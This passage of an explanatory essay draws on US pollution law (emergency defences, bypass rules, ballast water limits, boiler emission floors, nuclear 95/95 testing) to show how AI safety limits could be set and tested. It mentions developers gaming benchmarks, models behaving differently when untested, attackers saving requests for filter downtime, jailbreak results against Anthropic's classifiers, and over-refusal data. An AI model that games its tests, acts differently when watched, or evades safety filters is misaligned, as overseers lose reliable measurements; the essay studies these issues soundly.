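In *SSM Litigation Group v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Rao (2025) also rejected the second reason, and the court held that complete defences do not interrupt a limit. An exemption lifts the limit in advance, but a defence matters only after somebody has accused a company of exceeding a limit, so the limit must have been in force. EPA pointed out that the court in *Florida Electric* had called complete defences "functionally exemptions". Rao answered that the court had used the phrase only to distinguish them from defences against particular remedies, and had not considered whether they interrupt a limit.

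Oddly, these rulings allow EPA to excuse a plant from all liability, but not to take the smaller step of recording a violation and ruling out a fine. The courts drew this distinction because Congress gave judges the choice of penalty, regardless of which rule produces cleaner air.

When a plant has a real emergency, its neighbours breathe the same pollution and the plant pays no penalty, whether the law provides a complete defence or an exemption. The two differ when the plant can't prove there was an emergency. Suppose a plant has 20 malfunctions a year, 15 of them caused by poor maintenance. A blanket exemption for malfunctions excuses all 20, while the emergency defence excuses at most five.

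### EPA's follow-up in 2026

Environmental groups asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision conflicted with earlier ones. The court refused in January 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Rule*. EPA's *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026) then restored the defence on 1 June. The operator has to prove four things, using signed logs from the time or other relevant evidence:

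- There was an emergency, and the operator can identify its cause.
- The plant was running properly at the time.
- The operator took all reasonable steps to keep the excess emissions down.
- The operator notified the permitting authority within two working days of exceeding the limit.

The emergency defence applies only if the emergency was sudden, reasonably unforeseeable and beyond the operator's control. Bad design, a lack of preventive maintenance and operator error don't count. The defence can excuse a breach of a technology-based limit, but not of a harm-based one.

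The two working days run from the exceedance, even if the operator discovers it later, so an operator that monitors its plant badly may lose the defence before it learns of the exceedance. The EU's deadlines for reporting AI incidents instead run from discovery of the incident.

EPA (2026) argued that even well-run plants suffer unavoidable events, and that the threat of liability could raise the price of energy and household goods. Columbia Law School's *EPA Restores Emergency Related Affirmative Defense for Exceeding Emissions Limits* objects that the defence weakens the incentive to control emissions. This objection is most convincing for precautions that go beyond reasonable care. A plant that has already taken every reasonable step gains no further legal protection by buying a second backup system, though it might buy one if it could still be fined. If regulators check the logs, the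 objection is weaker for a badly maintained plant, because it can't use the defence.

Also in June, EPA's *Partial Withdrawals of Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan (SIP)* (2026) dropped some of the agency's demands on five states and the District of Columbia. West Virginia's "at all times except" rule is among the provisions that no longer need to change, but EPA noted that the court in *Florida Electric* had not decided whether these provisions were otherwise lawful. EPA still demands changes to other provisions in West Virginia, Illinois, the District of Columbia and the county that includes Memphis.

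On 1 September EPA issued a memo on how it will review state plans. According to *EPA's New SSM Memo* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, EPA will generally presume that a limit must be continuous if another part of the Act requires an emission limitation, if the state uses the limit expressly to meet an air quality standard, or if the state provides no relevant information. The memo isn't binding, but a state that wants a limit with interruptions will usually have to rebut this presumption with reasons and analysis.

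### Four ways to soften a continuous limit

The cases involve four devices, which differ mainly in whether the limit still applies and in who has to prove what.

| Device | Does the limit still apply? | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | No | The enforcer must show that the plant exceeded a limit that applied. The rule may require the plant to prove that it qualified for the exemption. |
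| Alternative standard for abnormal periods | A different limit applies | The enforcer must show that the plant broke the alternative standard. The regulator or state that wrote the standard must be able to justify it. |
| Affirmative defence | Yes | The enforcer must prove the exceedance. The plant must then prove every condition of the defence. |
| Enforcement discretion | Yes | The enforcer must prove the exceedance if it sues. The plant has nothing to prove, but no right to leniency. |

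An exemption is the cheapest option for a company, especially if it applies automatically, but its wording can make it stricter. The coal mine rules, for example, require the operator to prove that a storm caused the discharge before using the looser storm limits.

An alternative standard takes more work to write, because someone has to determine what a plant can achieve during a startup. The standard might be a higher numerical limit, or an instruction such as burning a cleaner fuel until the filters are warm enough to work. This approach fits the 2008 decision best, because some adequate standard then applies at every moment. EPA (2025) proposed in November of that year to replace an exemption for startups, shutdowns and malfunctions at certain boilers with a work practice standard.

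Under an affirmative defence, the company must produce the evidence, which makes sense because it has the logs and knows what went wrong. If the regulator instead uses its enforcement discretion not to sue, nobody has to produce evidence. In US pollution law, private citizens can often sue when the regulator does not, which is why the court objected to a state provision that might have stopped them.

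A tolerance built into the limit is different from all four. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, Delaware bans smoke of more than 20% opacity if it lasts for more than three minutes in an hour or 15 minutes in a day (about 1% of the day). A plant that produces such smoke for ten minutes spread over a day needs no excuse, because it hasn't broken the limit. Delaware's plan also suspends the limit during some startups and shutdowns, when the smoke can last for any length of time.

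### Upset, bypass and pH in water law

Water permits use several of these devices at once. The upset defence works much like the emergency defence for air, but the permit conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations require the operator to report the upset within 24 hours.

An upset is an accident, while a bypass is a decision to send wastewater around part of the treatment system. The permit conditions allow a bypass for essential maintenance if the discharge stays within its limits. They prohibit any other bypass, and the regulator may take action against the operator unless three conditions hold:

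- The bypass was unavoidable to prevent death, injury or severe property damage.
- There was no feasible alternative, such as storing the wastewater, using auxiliary treatment or doing the maintenance during normal downtime.
- The operator gave notice, if possible at least ten days ahead for a bypass it expected, or within 24 hours for one it did not.

An operator can't meet the second condition by saying it had no backup equipment if reasonable engineering judgement would have led it to install some for routine maintenance. Otherwise, a company could save money by not installing backups and then use their absence as an excuse. A bypass can also be a violation even when the water leaving the plant is clean enough, so the bypass rule restricts how a company runs its equipment as well as what it discharges.

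Sites that monitor pH continuously may be outside the permitted range for up to 7 hours and 26 minutes a month, with each excursion capped at 60 minutes. This is the same kind of tolerance as Delaware's. The total stays the same in shorter months, so it rises from 1% of a 31-day month to 1.1% of a 28-day February. A site would need at least eight excursions to use it all, though the permit writer can change the 60-minute cap for technical reasons. The excursions must be unintentional, so a site can't schedule seven hours of acidic discharge each month, but the allowance doesn't limit how far outside the range the pH may go.

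It makes sense to reserve this allowance for sites with continuous monitoring. A plant that is outside its pH range 1% of the time, at random, has only a 26% chance of detecting any excursion if it takes one sample a day for 30 days, while a continuous recorder would detect them all. With no allowance, a plant that installed the recorder would go from a probable clean record to certain violations, even though its discharge had not changed. A strict limit on AI systems could likewise favour a developer that tests its model once a month over one that checks every conversation.

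### Counting days of violation

The Clean Water Act sets the maximum penalty per day for each violation, so courts have had to decide how many days to count when a polluter breaks a monthly limit. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. Gwaltney of Smithfield* (1986), a case about a Virginia meat-packing plant, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit counted every day of the month. It rejected the company's argument that breaking a monthly average should count as one violation on one day, reasoning that if a limit covers more than a day, the maximum penalty should reflect the number of days in that period. The Supreme Court later set the judgment aside on a different question, but the Eleventh Circuit adopted the same way of counting in a 1990 case against Tyson Foods.

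At the current maximum of $68,445 a day, breaching one monthly average limit in a 30-day month could cost $2,053,350, even if most days were within the daily limit. Suppose a mine has a daily iron limit of 7.0 mg/l and a 30-day average limit of 3.5 mg/l, and its water contains 3.0 mg/l on 29 days. If the water contains 15 mg/l on the remaining day, the average is 3.4, so the mine has broken only the daily limit and faces at most $68,445. If the water contains 25 mg/l on that day, the average is 3.7 and the mine has broken the monthly limit too. The judge must then decide whether to count that day twice, once for each limit, but the maximum is above $2 million either way. Judges can impose much less, using factors like those in the cement case.

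An averaging period therefore gives a company more room to vary from day to day, but a breach can be far more expensive. A regulator treating a monthly AI limit the same way would have to state how many violations a month over the limit counts as. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation but has no rule for counting days.

### An hour without a safety filter

Suppose a law forbids an AI system to comply with more than 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests in any hour. The system normally complies with 4 per 1,000, because an automatic filter catches most of what the model would answer. One night the developer turns the filter off for an hour to update it but keeps the system open to the public. Without the filter, the system complies with 200 per 1,000. If 500 dangerous requests arrive in that hour, it answers 100 of them instead of 2.

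The developer has broken the hourly limit. If requests arrived evenly, its rate averaged 12.2 per 1,000 over the day and 4.3 over 30 days, so it would also have broken a daily average limit of 10 per 1,000 but easily met a 30-day one. A 60-minute tolerance like the one for pH wouldn't excuse the breach, because the developer took the filter down on purpose.

If the rule exempted updates, an hour without the filter during an update would not be a violation. The developer would have no legal reason to update faster or to close the system for that hour, and it might be tempted to call any outage an update. If the regulator had to prove otherwise, it would need the developer's internal records. An attacker who learned when the filter goes down could also save the worst requests for that hour, a danger that doesn't arise with river pollution.

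With **enforcement discretion**, one hour over the limit would still be a violation, but the regulator could decide it wasn't worth a lawsuit. The developer wouldn't be entitled to that decision. The public's remaining protection would depend on who else could sue. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a decision not to sue would be close to an exemption granted afterwards.

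An affirmative defence modelled on EPA's emergency rule would fail, because a planned update is foreseeable and within the developer's control. The developer would have a better case if a flood had cut the power to the filter's servers. It would still have to show that it had run the filter properly, had taken all reasonable steps, such as closing the system, and had reported the failure within two working days. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter, so it would have missed that deadline.

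An **alternative standard** suits the planned update best. While the main filter was down, the developer might have to run its previous version, refuse all questions about pathogens and explosives, or admit only vetted users. The regulator would have to prove that the developer had broken this temporary rule, which it could do from a log of which filter was running and who had access. Under the reasoning of the 2008 decision, an instruction to "take reasonable care during updates" would not be enough. The bypass rule suggests also asking whether the developer needed to take the filter down at all. If it could have kept the old filter running until the new one was ready, the law need not excuse the hour without a filter.

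## What "on all parameters" means

The hour without a filter broke a limit on one parameter. Most permits and safety policies limit several, so they also need a rule for combining the results. The opposite of a conjunctive rule is a weighted score, a form of the offsetting rule in which some parameters can count for more than others:

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>/c<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>/c<sub>n</sub> ≤ 1

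Here x is a measurement, c is the limit for that parameter, and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and whoever chooses them decides how much a good result on one parameter can offset bad results on others.

### Five limits on ballast water

Ships take on ballast water in one port to stay stable and release it in another, along with anything still alive in it. The eCFR's *Standards for Specific Discharges Incidental to the Normal Operation of a Vessel* contains five biological limits for the discharge:

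| Parameter | Limit |
|---|---|
| Living organisms of 50 micrometres or more, typically tiny animals | Fewer than 10 per cubic metre |
| Living organisms from 10 to just under 50 micrometres, typically algae | Fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| Toxin-producing cholera bacteria | Less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 ml |
| *E. coli* | Less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 ml |
| Intestinal enterococci | Less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 ml |

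All five are instantaneous maximums, so a ship can't average a dirty hour with a clean one. Coast Guard regulations similarly require ships with approved treatment systems to meet their ballast water standard "at all times of discharge".

A limit on the total number of organisms would protect the water poorly. A cubic metre contains a million millilitres, so water at the limit for both sizes holds 10 large organisms and 10 million small ones per cubic metre. A ship could release 1,000 times the permitted number of large organisms and raise the total by only 0.1%.

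A ballast water treatment system can meet one limit and fail another. *Effectiveness of ballast water management systems in the Great Lakes* (Casas-Monroy, Deb and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 tests on ten working ships, with water sampled before and after treatment. All 11 discharges met the limit for small organisms, but only six met the limit for large ones. Of the other five, one was slightly over, at 12 per cubic metre, and four had between 73 and 803. The ship with 803 had taken in water with 107,577, so its system had removed 99.3% of the large organisms, as well as all the small ones the researchers could detect. A score based on the percentage removed would rate that ship as excellent, even though its discharge was 80 times the limit for large organisms.

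The ship at 12 per cubic metre had no detectable small organisms. If the two size classes had equal weights, its score would be 0.6 and it would pass. It would fail only if large organisms carried more than 83% of the weight.

Separate limits suit ballast water because the harms are separate. Fewer cholera bacteria won't stop a foreign mussel from spreading. Adding results makes more sense when several parameters measure risks of the same harm. Toxicologists often divide the dose of each chemical by its safe dose and add up the ratios. Five chemicals that damage the liver, each at 30% of its safe dose, would pass five separate limits, but their ratios would add up to 1.5, above the usual limit of 1. A regulator can use both methods, as the EU's AI Act does when it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

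The ballast water rule also limits the chemicals that ships use to kill organisms. A ship that treats its water with chlorine or ozone may release no more than 100 micrograms of leftover oxidisers per litre. Without that limit, a ship could meet all five biological limits while discharging heavily chlorinated water into the harbour.

### Limits that no single boiler had met

A regulator that sets each limit at the best performance it can find must decide whether one real system has to have met all the limits together. EPA faced this question in its 2011 rules for industrial boilers and waste incinerators. For most types of large boiler, it limited particulate matter (fine dust), hydrogen chloride, mercury and carbon monoxide. The minimum strictness of each limit had to reflect the best-performing boilers, but a boiler that was among the best for one pollutant could be among the worst for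 another. EPA therefore ranked the boilers separately for each pollutant.

An invented example shows the effect. Emissions are in arbitrary units, and the limits exclude the allowance that EPA adds for normal variation.

| Boiler | Dust | Hydrogen chloride | Mercury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2** | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| B | 6 | **3** | 5 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 8 | **1** | 16 |
| Limit for new boilers | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

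No boiler meets all three limits. If EPA had instead taken every limit from boiler B, which has the lowest total, the mercury limit would be five times the level boiler C achieves.

The real rules had the same feature. According to the D.C. Circuit's *American Forest and Paper Assn v. EPA* (2016), usually called *U.S. Sugar v. EPA*, at least two subcategories had no boiler that had met every floor: new boilers burning heavy oil and existing stoker-fed coal boilers. Of 28 small incinerators at remote sites, two met all the limits for existing units and none met all those for new ones.

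Companies objected that EPA had based its limits on a "hypothetical composite" that combined the best results of several real units. The Clean Air Act refers to the control that the best similar unit has achieved in practice. The companies took this to mean that the results of one unit, the best overall, should set the limit for every pollutant. They had reason to worry, since it might be impossible to meet all the limits at once if no unit had ever done so.

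The court upheld EPA's method. It found that the Act doesn't specify how to identify the best unit, and that the purpose of identifying it is to reduce each listed pollutant. It also saw no good way to rank boilers overall. If EPA added up the emissions, the boiler with the lowest total might release very little of some pollutants and a lot of others, which would make some limits strict and others lenient arbitrarily. If EPA gave more weight to the more dangerous pollutants, it would have to rank their risks without guidance from Congress, which had meant the floors to reflect technology, not risk.

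EPA had found no technical obstacle to combining the controls. If boiler A has a good dust filter and boiler B has a good scrubber for acid gases, a new boiler can have both. If nobody had a reason to build such a boiler, its absence is weak evidence that it can't be built. The companies cited Senator Durenberger's 1990 remark that where two technologies can't be used together, EPA should choose the one that is best for health and the environment as a whole. The court accepted this for incompatible technologies, but the companies hadn't identified any.

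The decision rested partly on the court's deference to EPA's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court hearing the case today would have to decide for itself which reading was best.

The companies suspected that some incinerators had low sulphur emissions only because they were burning low-sulphur waste during the test. The court rejected this argument for lack of evidence, but it deserves more weight. If it is true, choosing the best result separately for each pollutant selects the luckiest results, which no equipment can reproduce all at once. The same problem could arise in AI testing if a regulator set the limit on each of 20 small tests at the best score among a dozen developers. Some of those scores would reflect chance, and a model really as good as the best developer's on every test could still fail several of the limits.

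### What a surrogate has to prove

EPA used surrogate parameters for some pollutants instead of setting a separate limit for each one. Carbon monoxide was the surrogate for many organic pollutants, since a boiler that burns its fuel incompletely tends to release both. In the rule for smaller boilers, dust was the surrogate for toxic metals other than mercury. Surrogates save a lot of testing, but a plant can meet "all" the limits without anyone measuring the substances that cause the harm.

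In the same case, the court ordered EPA to explain adequately why carbon monoxide was a reasonable surrogate for organic pollutants other than dioxins and furans, according to Justia's summary, *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016). It left the carbon monoxide limits in force in the meantime because it believed EPA could do so, according to Quarles & Brady's *DC Circ. Sends EPA Back To Industrial Boiler Drawing Board*.

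The Sierra Club had objected both to the surrogate and to EPA's treatment of controls that clean the exhaust after combustion. Carbon monoxide is a less reliable surrogate for organic pollutants if such controls remove those pollutants without changing the carbon monoxide. Suppose two boilers emit the same amount of carbon monoxide, but one has a filter that halves its organic pollutants. The two would rank equally by carbon monoxide, and the limit would not reflect the filter's effect.

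The ballast water standard also relies on surrogates. Its only limits for organisms smaller than 10 micrometres are for the three bacteria. *International shipping as a potent vector for spreading marine parasites* considers it highly unlikely that these can represent the many parasites in ballast water, most of which are that small. A ship could therefore meet every limit in the table and still spread a parasite that kills oysters.

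A surrogate can also raise false alarms. *Examining the performance of three ballast water compliance monitoring devices* compared microscope counts with quick tests, including one for ATP, a molecule that living cells use to carry energy. The microscope counts put 10 of 20 seawater samples over the limit for large organisms. The ATP test flagged 14, so if the microscope counts were right, at least four ships would have wrongly failed.

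Almost every AI parameter is a surrogate. Nobody can measure how many real attacks a model would enable before releasing it, so developers measure its success on a simulated attack or count how often it answers a fixed set of dangerous requests. The boiler case suggests two checks on such a benchmark:

- **Can the score improve while the danger stays the same?** A developer could train its model to refuse the known test requests without making it any more likely to refuse new ones.
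- **Can the danger change while the score stays the same?** A model that never completes a 32-step attack alone scores zero, but it might still get a skilled attacker through the three hardest steps.

A regulator could ask a developer for evidence on both before relying on the benchmark. For example, the developer could compare how people perform on realistic tasks with and without the model, and test refusals with requests its staff had never seen. It would have to gather this evidence again for new models, because the link between a benchmark and real attacks may change over time, unlike the chemistry that links carbon monoxide to organic pollutants.

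Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a rule broader. Five chemistry quizzes that all test textbook knowledge measure roughly one parameter, and a model could stay within all five limits while being very good at laboratory troubleshooting.

### One capability or all of them

A rule based on trigger thresholds must use "any" rather than "all" to have the same effect as a safety limit that must hold on every parameter. If the rule restricts a model when *any* capability exceeds its threshold, the model avoids the restriction only if every capability is below its threshold. A rule that restricts a model only when *all* the capabilities exceed their thresholds is far more lenient.

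A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to the right equipment, carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Future of Life Institute (2025) proposes something between this either-or rule and a rule that requires every condition to be met. Its risk tiers depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system. A system that is strong in just one is above the lowest tier, which has no requirements.

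Meta's first framework used an all-of rule, meaning every condition had to be met, but only as an early screen. In a passage that Wccftech quotes, the first tests check whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present" and whether the model is good enough at each. If both were true, Meta would investigate further whether the model could "uniquely enable" an attack.

This makes sense for a single route to harm. If an attack requires designing, producing and releasing a pathogen, a model that can do only one of these can't carry out the attack alone. Google DeepMind likewise defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for one of the main routes to severe harm. A sensible rule could combine the two types by restricting any model that has every capability needed for at least one route.

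A rule that flags a model only if it has every capability needed to cause harm can miss dangerous models, because a model rarely has to do everything alone. An attacker who already knows how to produce a pathogen needs help only with the design, and another AI system could supply a missing step. The rule can also fail when tests miss capabilities. If a model has all five required capabilities and each test has an independent 90% chance of detecting its target, the tests will detect all five only 59% of the time.

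Meta has since changed its wording. The threshold in its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, while the threshold in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new threshold is easier to reach, because a model can contribute substantially even if the attacker supplies a missing capability or could have used another tool. However, Meta used to promise to "stop development" if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, and the sentence that contained this promise now refers only to a table of measures.

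The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a second threshold, applied after a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer then assesses whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. A developer could use an any-one rule at the first stage, requiring safeguards if any capability is dangerous, and a conjunctive rule at the second, releasing the model only if every safeguard is adequate.

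### The SAFE AI Operating Point

Toh and Jain want a five-dimensional ceiling called the SAFE AI Operating Point. The SAFE AI Foundation, a US organisation, proposed it in August 2026 as the point beyond which humans can't keep effective control of AI. Toh and Jain don't give units or limits for the dimensions. The table lists what an inspector might measure for each.

| Dimension | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
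|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success on tests of dangerous skills | The tests are surrogates and go out of date |
| Behaviour | Rate of deception or of complying with dangerous requests | A model may behave differently when it isn't being tested |
| Society | Fraud losses or jobs lost | Many systems and other causes contribute |
| Governance | Whether the developer has audits, incident reports and a way to shut the system down | A checklist shows that a procedure exists, not that it works |
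| Ethics | Differences in error rates between groups of people | No single measure covers the subject, and people disagree about what is fair |

Capability and behaviour could have numerical limits now, though imperfect ones, and parts of governance could have yes-or-no requirements. A developer can't control a country's total fraud losses, so a limit on them would have the same weakness as San Francisco's permit conditions on the quality of the water it discharged into.

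A rule that must hold on every parameter works only if someone can check each one. If one of the five has no agreed measurement, an inspector can't confirm that a system complies, and in practice will probably ignore that parameter. Toh and Jain's formula for the boundary, C ≤ C<sub>max</sub>, contains only capability. The other four parameters can affect the result only by changing C<sub>max</sub>, and the formula doesn't specify how.

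Toh and Jain grade autonomy on a five-level scale. At level 0 a system only answers direct prompts, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. A conjunctive rule can forbid level 4. The levels don't work properly in a weighted score, because level 4 isn't twice as much autonomy as level 2.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose separate risk budgets for an AI system's data, hardware and models. Exceeding any one budget is a breach. They acknowledge that nobody can observe these risks directly and that a system's behaviour may not reveal which component is responsible. Their method therefore estimates each component's share of the risk from how the system interacts with its surroundings.

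That makes separate limits less reliable than they look. Suppose the budgets are 4 units for data, 3 for hardware and 3 for models, and the estimates are 5, 2 and 2. The data estimate exceeds its budget. If a different calibration attributes one of those units to hardware, the estimates become 4, 3 and 2, and all three are within budget although the system is just as dangerous. Limits on iron and manganese in a mine's water don't have this problem, because a laboratory can measure each metal separately.

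### Limits that pull against each other

A developer can make an AI system refuse every dangerous request by making it refuse everything. But then a nurse who asks about a fatal drug dose, or a company's security team that asks how an attack works, gets no help. A limit on refusals of harmless requests prevents this, much as the chlorine limit prevents ships from using too much chlorine to sterilise their ballast water.

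Published results suggest that the conflict is common. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This shows that few developers had avoided the problem, though a correlation across models doesn't prove that making one model safer must make it refuse more harmless requests.

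Anthropic's experience with automatic filters is more direct evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding one method that reliably defeated it. But that version refused 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for ordinary use. A later version cut the success rate of machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model.

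Suppose a regulator had capped the success rate of attacks at 5% and the increase in refusals of ordinary traffic at one percentage point. The unprotected model would have failed the first limit and the early filter would have failed the second, but the later version would have met both. A regulator that had looked only at the first two systems might have concluded that no system could meet both limits, as the companies argued about the boilers.

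Not every conflict will be so easy to resolve. Before combining the best result on each parameter, a regulator should check whether one system can use all the methods behind those results, as EPA did for boilers. If it can't, the regulator could follow Durenberger's advice, choose the safeguard that protects people best overall, and take every limit from it, while still requiring that all the limits be met.

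## How much testing shows that a limit holds

Small chances of failure add up when a system has to meet every limit every day. Suppose an AI system has ten limits and stays within each one on 99.99% of days, so that it breaks any particular limit about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the breaches are independent, meaning that a breach of one limit on one day doesn't change the odds of any other breach. A clean year then takes 3,650 good results (ten parameters on each of 365 days), and the chance of getting them all is:

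0.9999<sup>3,650</sup> = 0.694

The system would break at least one limit in about three years out of ten. To have a 95% chance of going a year without breaking any limit, it could break each one only about once in 195 years.

Real breaches often have a common cause. If one filter protects all ten parameters, and any failure breaks all ten limits at once, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.9999<sup>365</sup>, or 96%. A regulator that doesn't know how the breaches are related can add up the 3,650 chances of 0.01%, which gives 36.5%. The chance of at least one breach in the year can't be higher than that.

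All of this assumes that somebody already knows the 99.99%. In practice a tester has to estimate it.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails a share p of tests at random, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row. So if a system does pass 300, a failure rate of 1% or more is hard to believe, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 5% and solving for p gives a rule that is easy to remember:

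upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure.

The 95% describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were one in a million or worse, at most one in 20 such series of tests would show no failures. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

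A rule that allows no failures is hard on good systems. A system that fails exactly once in a million tests has only a 5% chance of passing three million. The rule-maker can allow a few failures if it also requires more tests:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million | Failure rate that gives a system a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1 in 58 million |
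| 1 | 4.7 million | 1 in 13 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 1 in 7.7 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 1 in 2.7 million |

If no failures are allowed, a developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system that fails 58 times less often than the limit permits. If ten are allowed, three times less often is more than enough. The public gets the same protection in every row of the table, so the extra tests mainly benefit the developer. The tester must choose a row before testing starts, because otherwise a developer whose system failed once would switch to a row that allows more failures.

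### Failures too rare to test for

Some limits are far below one in a million. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

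Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before it failed. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

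Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust it, the observer should give it even odds of running another 1,000 without a failure. The same odds for a billion hours would require the observer to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers ran a military-style command and control system and repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The testers had found the common faults early, and the remaining ones were rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record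 from before the repair doesn't fully count as evidence about the repaired system. AI developers who patch a model each time someone finds a new way around its limits will probably see much the same pattern.

A development method's good track record is also not enough to show that a limit holds. If a method has produced an adequate system in all ten of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of being adequate.

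In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic argument from 1993 still held. But they objected to readers who took it to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Cheap computing had already raised it by letting engineers simulate far more use. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that checked the results was reliable.

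If one test of an AI system takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can finish three million tests in a little over eight hours, and three billion in less than a year. But somebody also has to judge the answers. If an automatic judge checks the three million answers and misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound on the failure rate doubles to two in a million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people have to read about 300 false alarms before they can call the record clean.

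A developer who uses two filters to avoid so much testing has to assume that they fail independently. Showing that each one misses no more than one dangerous request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests per filter with no misses. If the filters fail independently, together they miss no more than one in a million. Engineers made this argument for flight software, with separate teams writing separate versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini argued that independence is unlikely because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. If the second filter misses even 10% of what gets past the first, the pair could miss one dangerous request in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

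### Fifty-nine simulated accidents

The tests discussed so far each have one result, pass or fail. Nuclear engineers have argued for more than 20 years about how many tests they need when each test produces several measurements, each with its own limit.

If a large cooling pipe breaks in a reactor, the emergency cooling has to stop the fuel from overheating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five acceptance criteria for such an accident. One limits the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200°F, and another limits local oxidation of the cladding to 17%. Engineers can't break pipes in working reactors to collect data, so they simulate the accident many times on a computer, choosing the uncertain conditions at random for each run.

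Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, explains that the US industry has to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible accidents stay within the limit. Engineers call this "95/95". They calculate the number of runs with a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941, and which a German safety institute brought into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017):

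confidence = 1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>

Each run has a 95% chance of producing a temperature below the 95th percentile, the level that only the hottest 5% of accidents exceed. The chance that all N runs fall below it is 0.95<sup>N</sup>. With 59 runs this is 4.85%, so the engineers can be just over 95% confident that the hottest run is above the 95th percentile. If that run stays below 2,200°F, they have shown with that confidence that at least 95% of accidents would too. The 3/n rule gives nearly the same number of runs, since 3 divided by 5% is 60. The 0.95<sup>N</sup> formula works for any distribution of temperatures.

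Shockling, who worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, tested the method on a collection of more than 2,700 simulated accidents whose true 95th-percentile temperature was 1,771°F. He drew 59 of them at random, recorded the highest temperature, and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest temperature fell below the true 95th percentile about 5% of the time, as the theory predicts. On average it was 1,921°F, or 150°F too high, so the method is cautious, but its results also vary widely from sample to sample. With 181 runs, engineers can use the fifth-hottest result instead of the hottest, and in Shockling's trials this cut the average excess to about 70°F and the spread by more than half. He points out that both regulators and plant operators should prefer the larger sample.

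Pál and Makai (2013) are more critical in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*. If two teams each do 59 runs, the second team has a 50% chance of getting a higher maximum than the first. In their own experiment with 1,000 sets of 59 runs, the maximum ranged from 22 to 132, although the true 95th percentile was about 28. They also note that the method can miss rare dangers completely. If 1% of the possible accidents exceed the limit, 59 runs have a 55% chance of finding none of them. The 95/95 claim would still be true in that case, because it allows up to one accident in 20 to exceed the limit.

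No number of runs can show that the limit itself is right. The temperature and oxidation limits date from 1973 and came from experiments on fresh cladding. The NRC later commissioned new experiments because nobody had validated the limits for cladding that had spent time in a reactor.

### The dispute over several outputs

Guba, Makai and Pál argued in 2003 that 59 runs are too few when a simulation has several outputs. Shockling uses their approach and gets 93 runs for two outputs and 124 for three.

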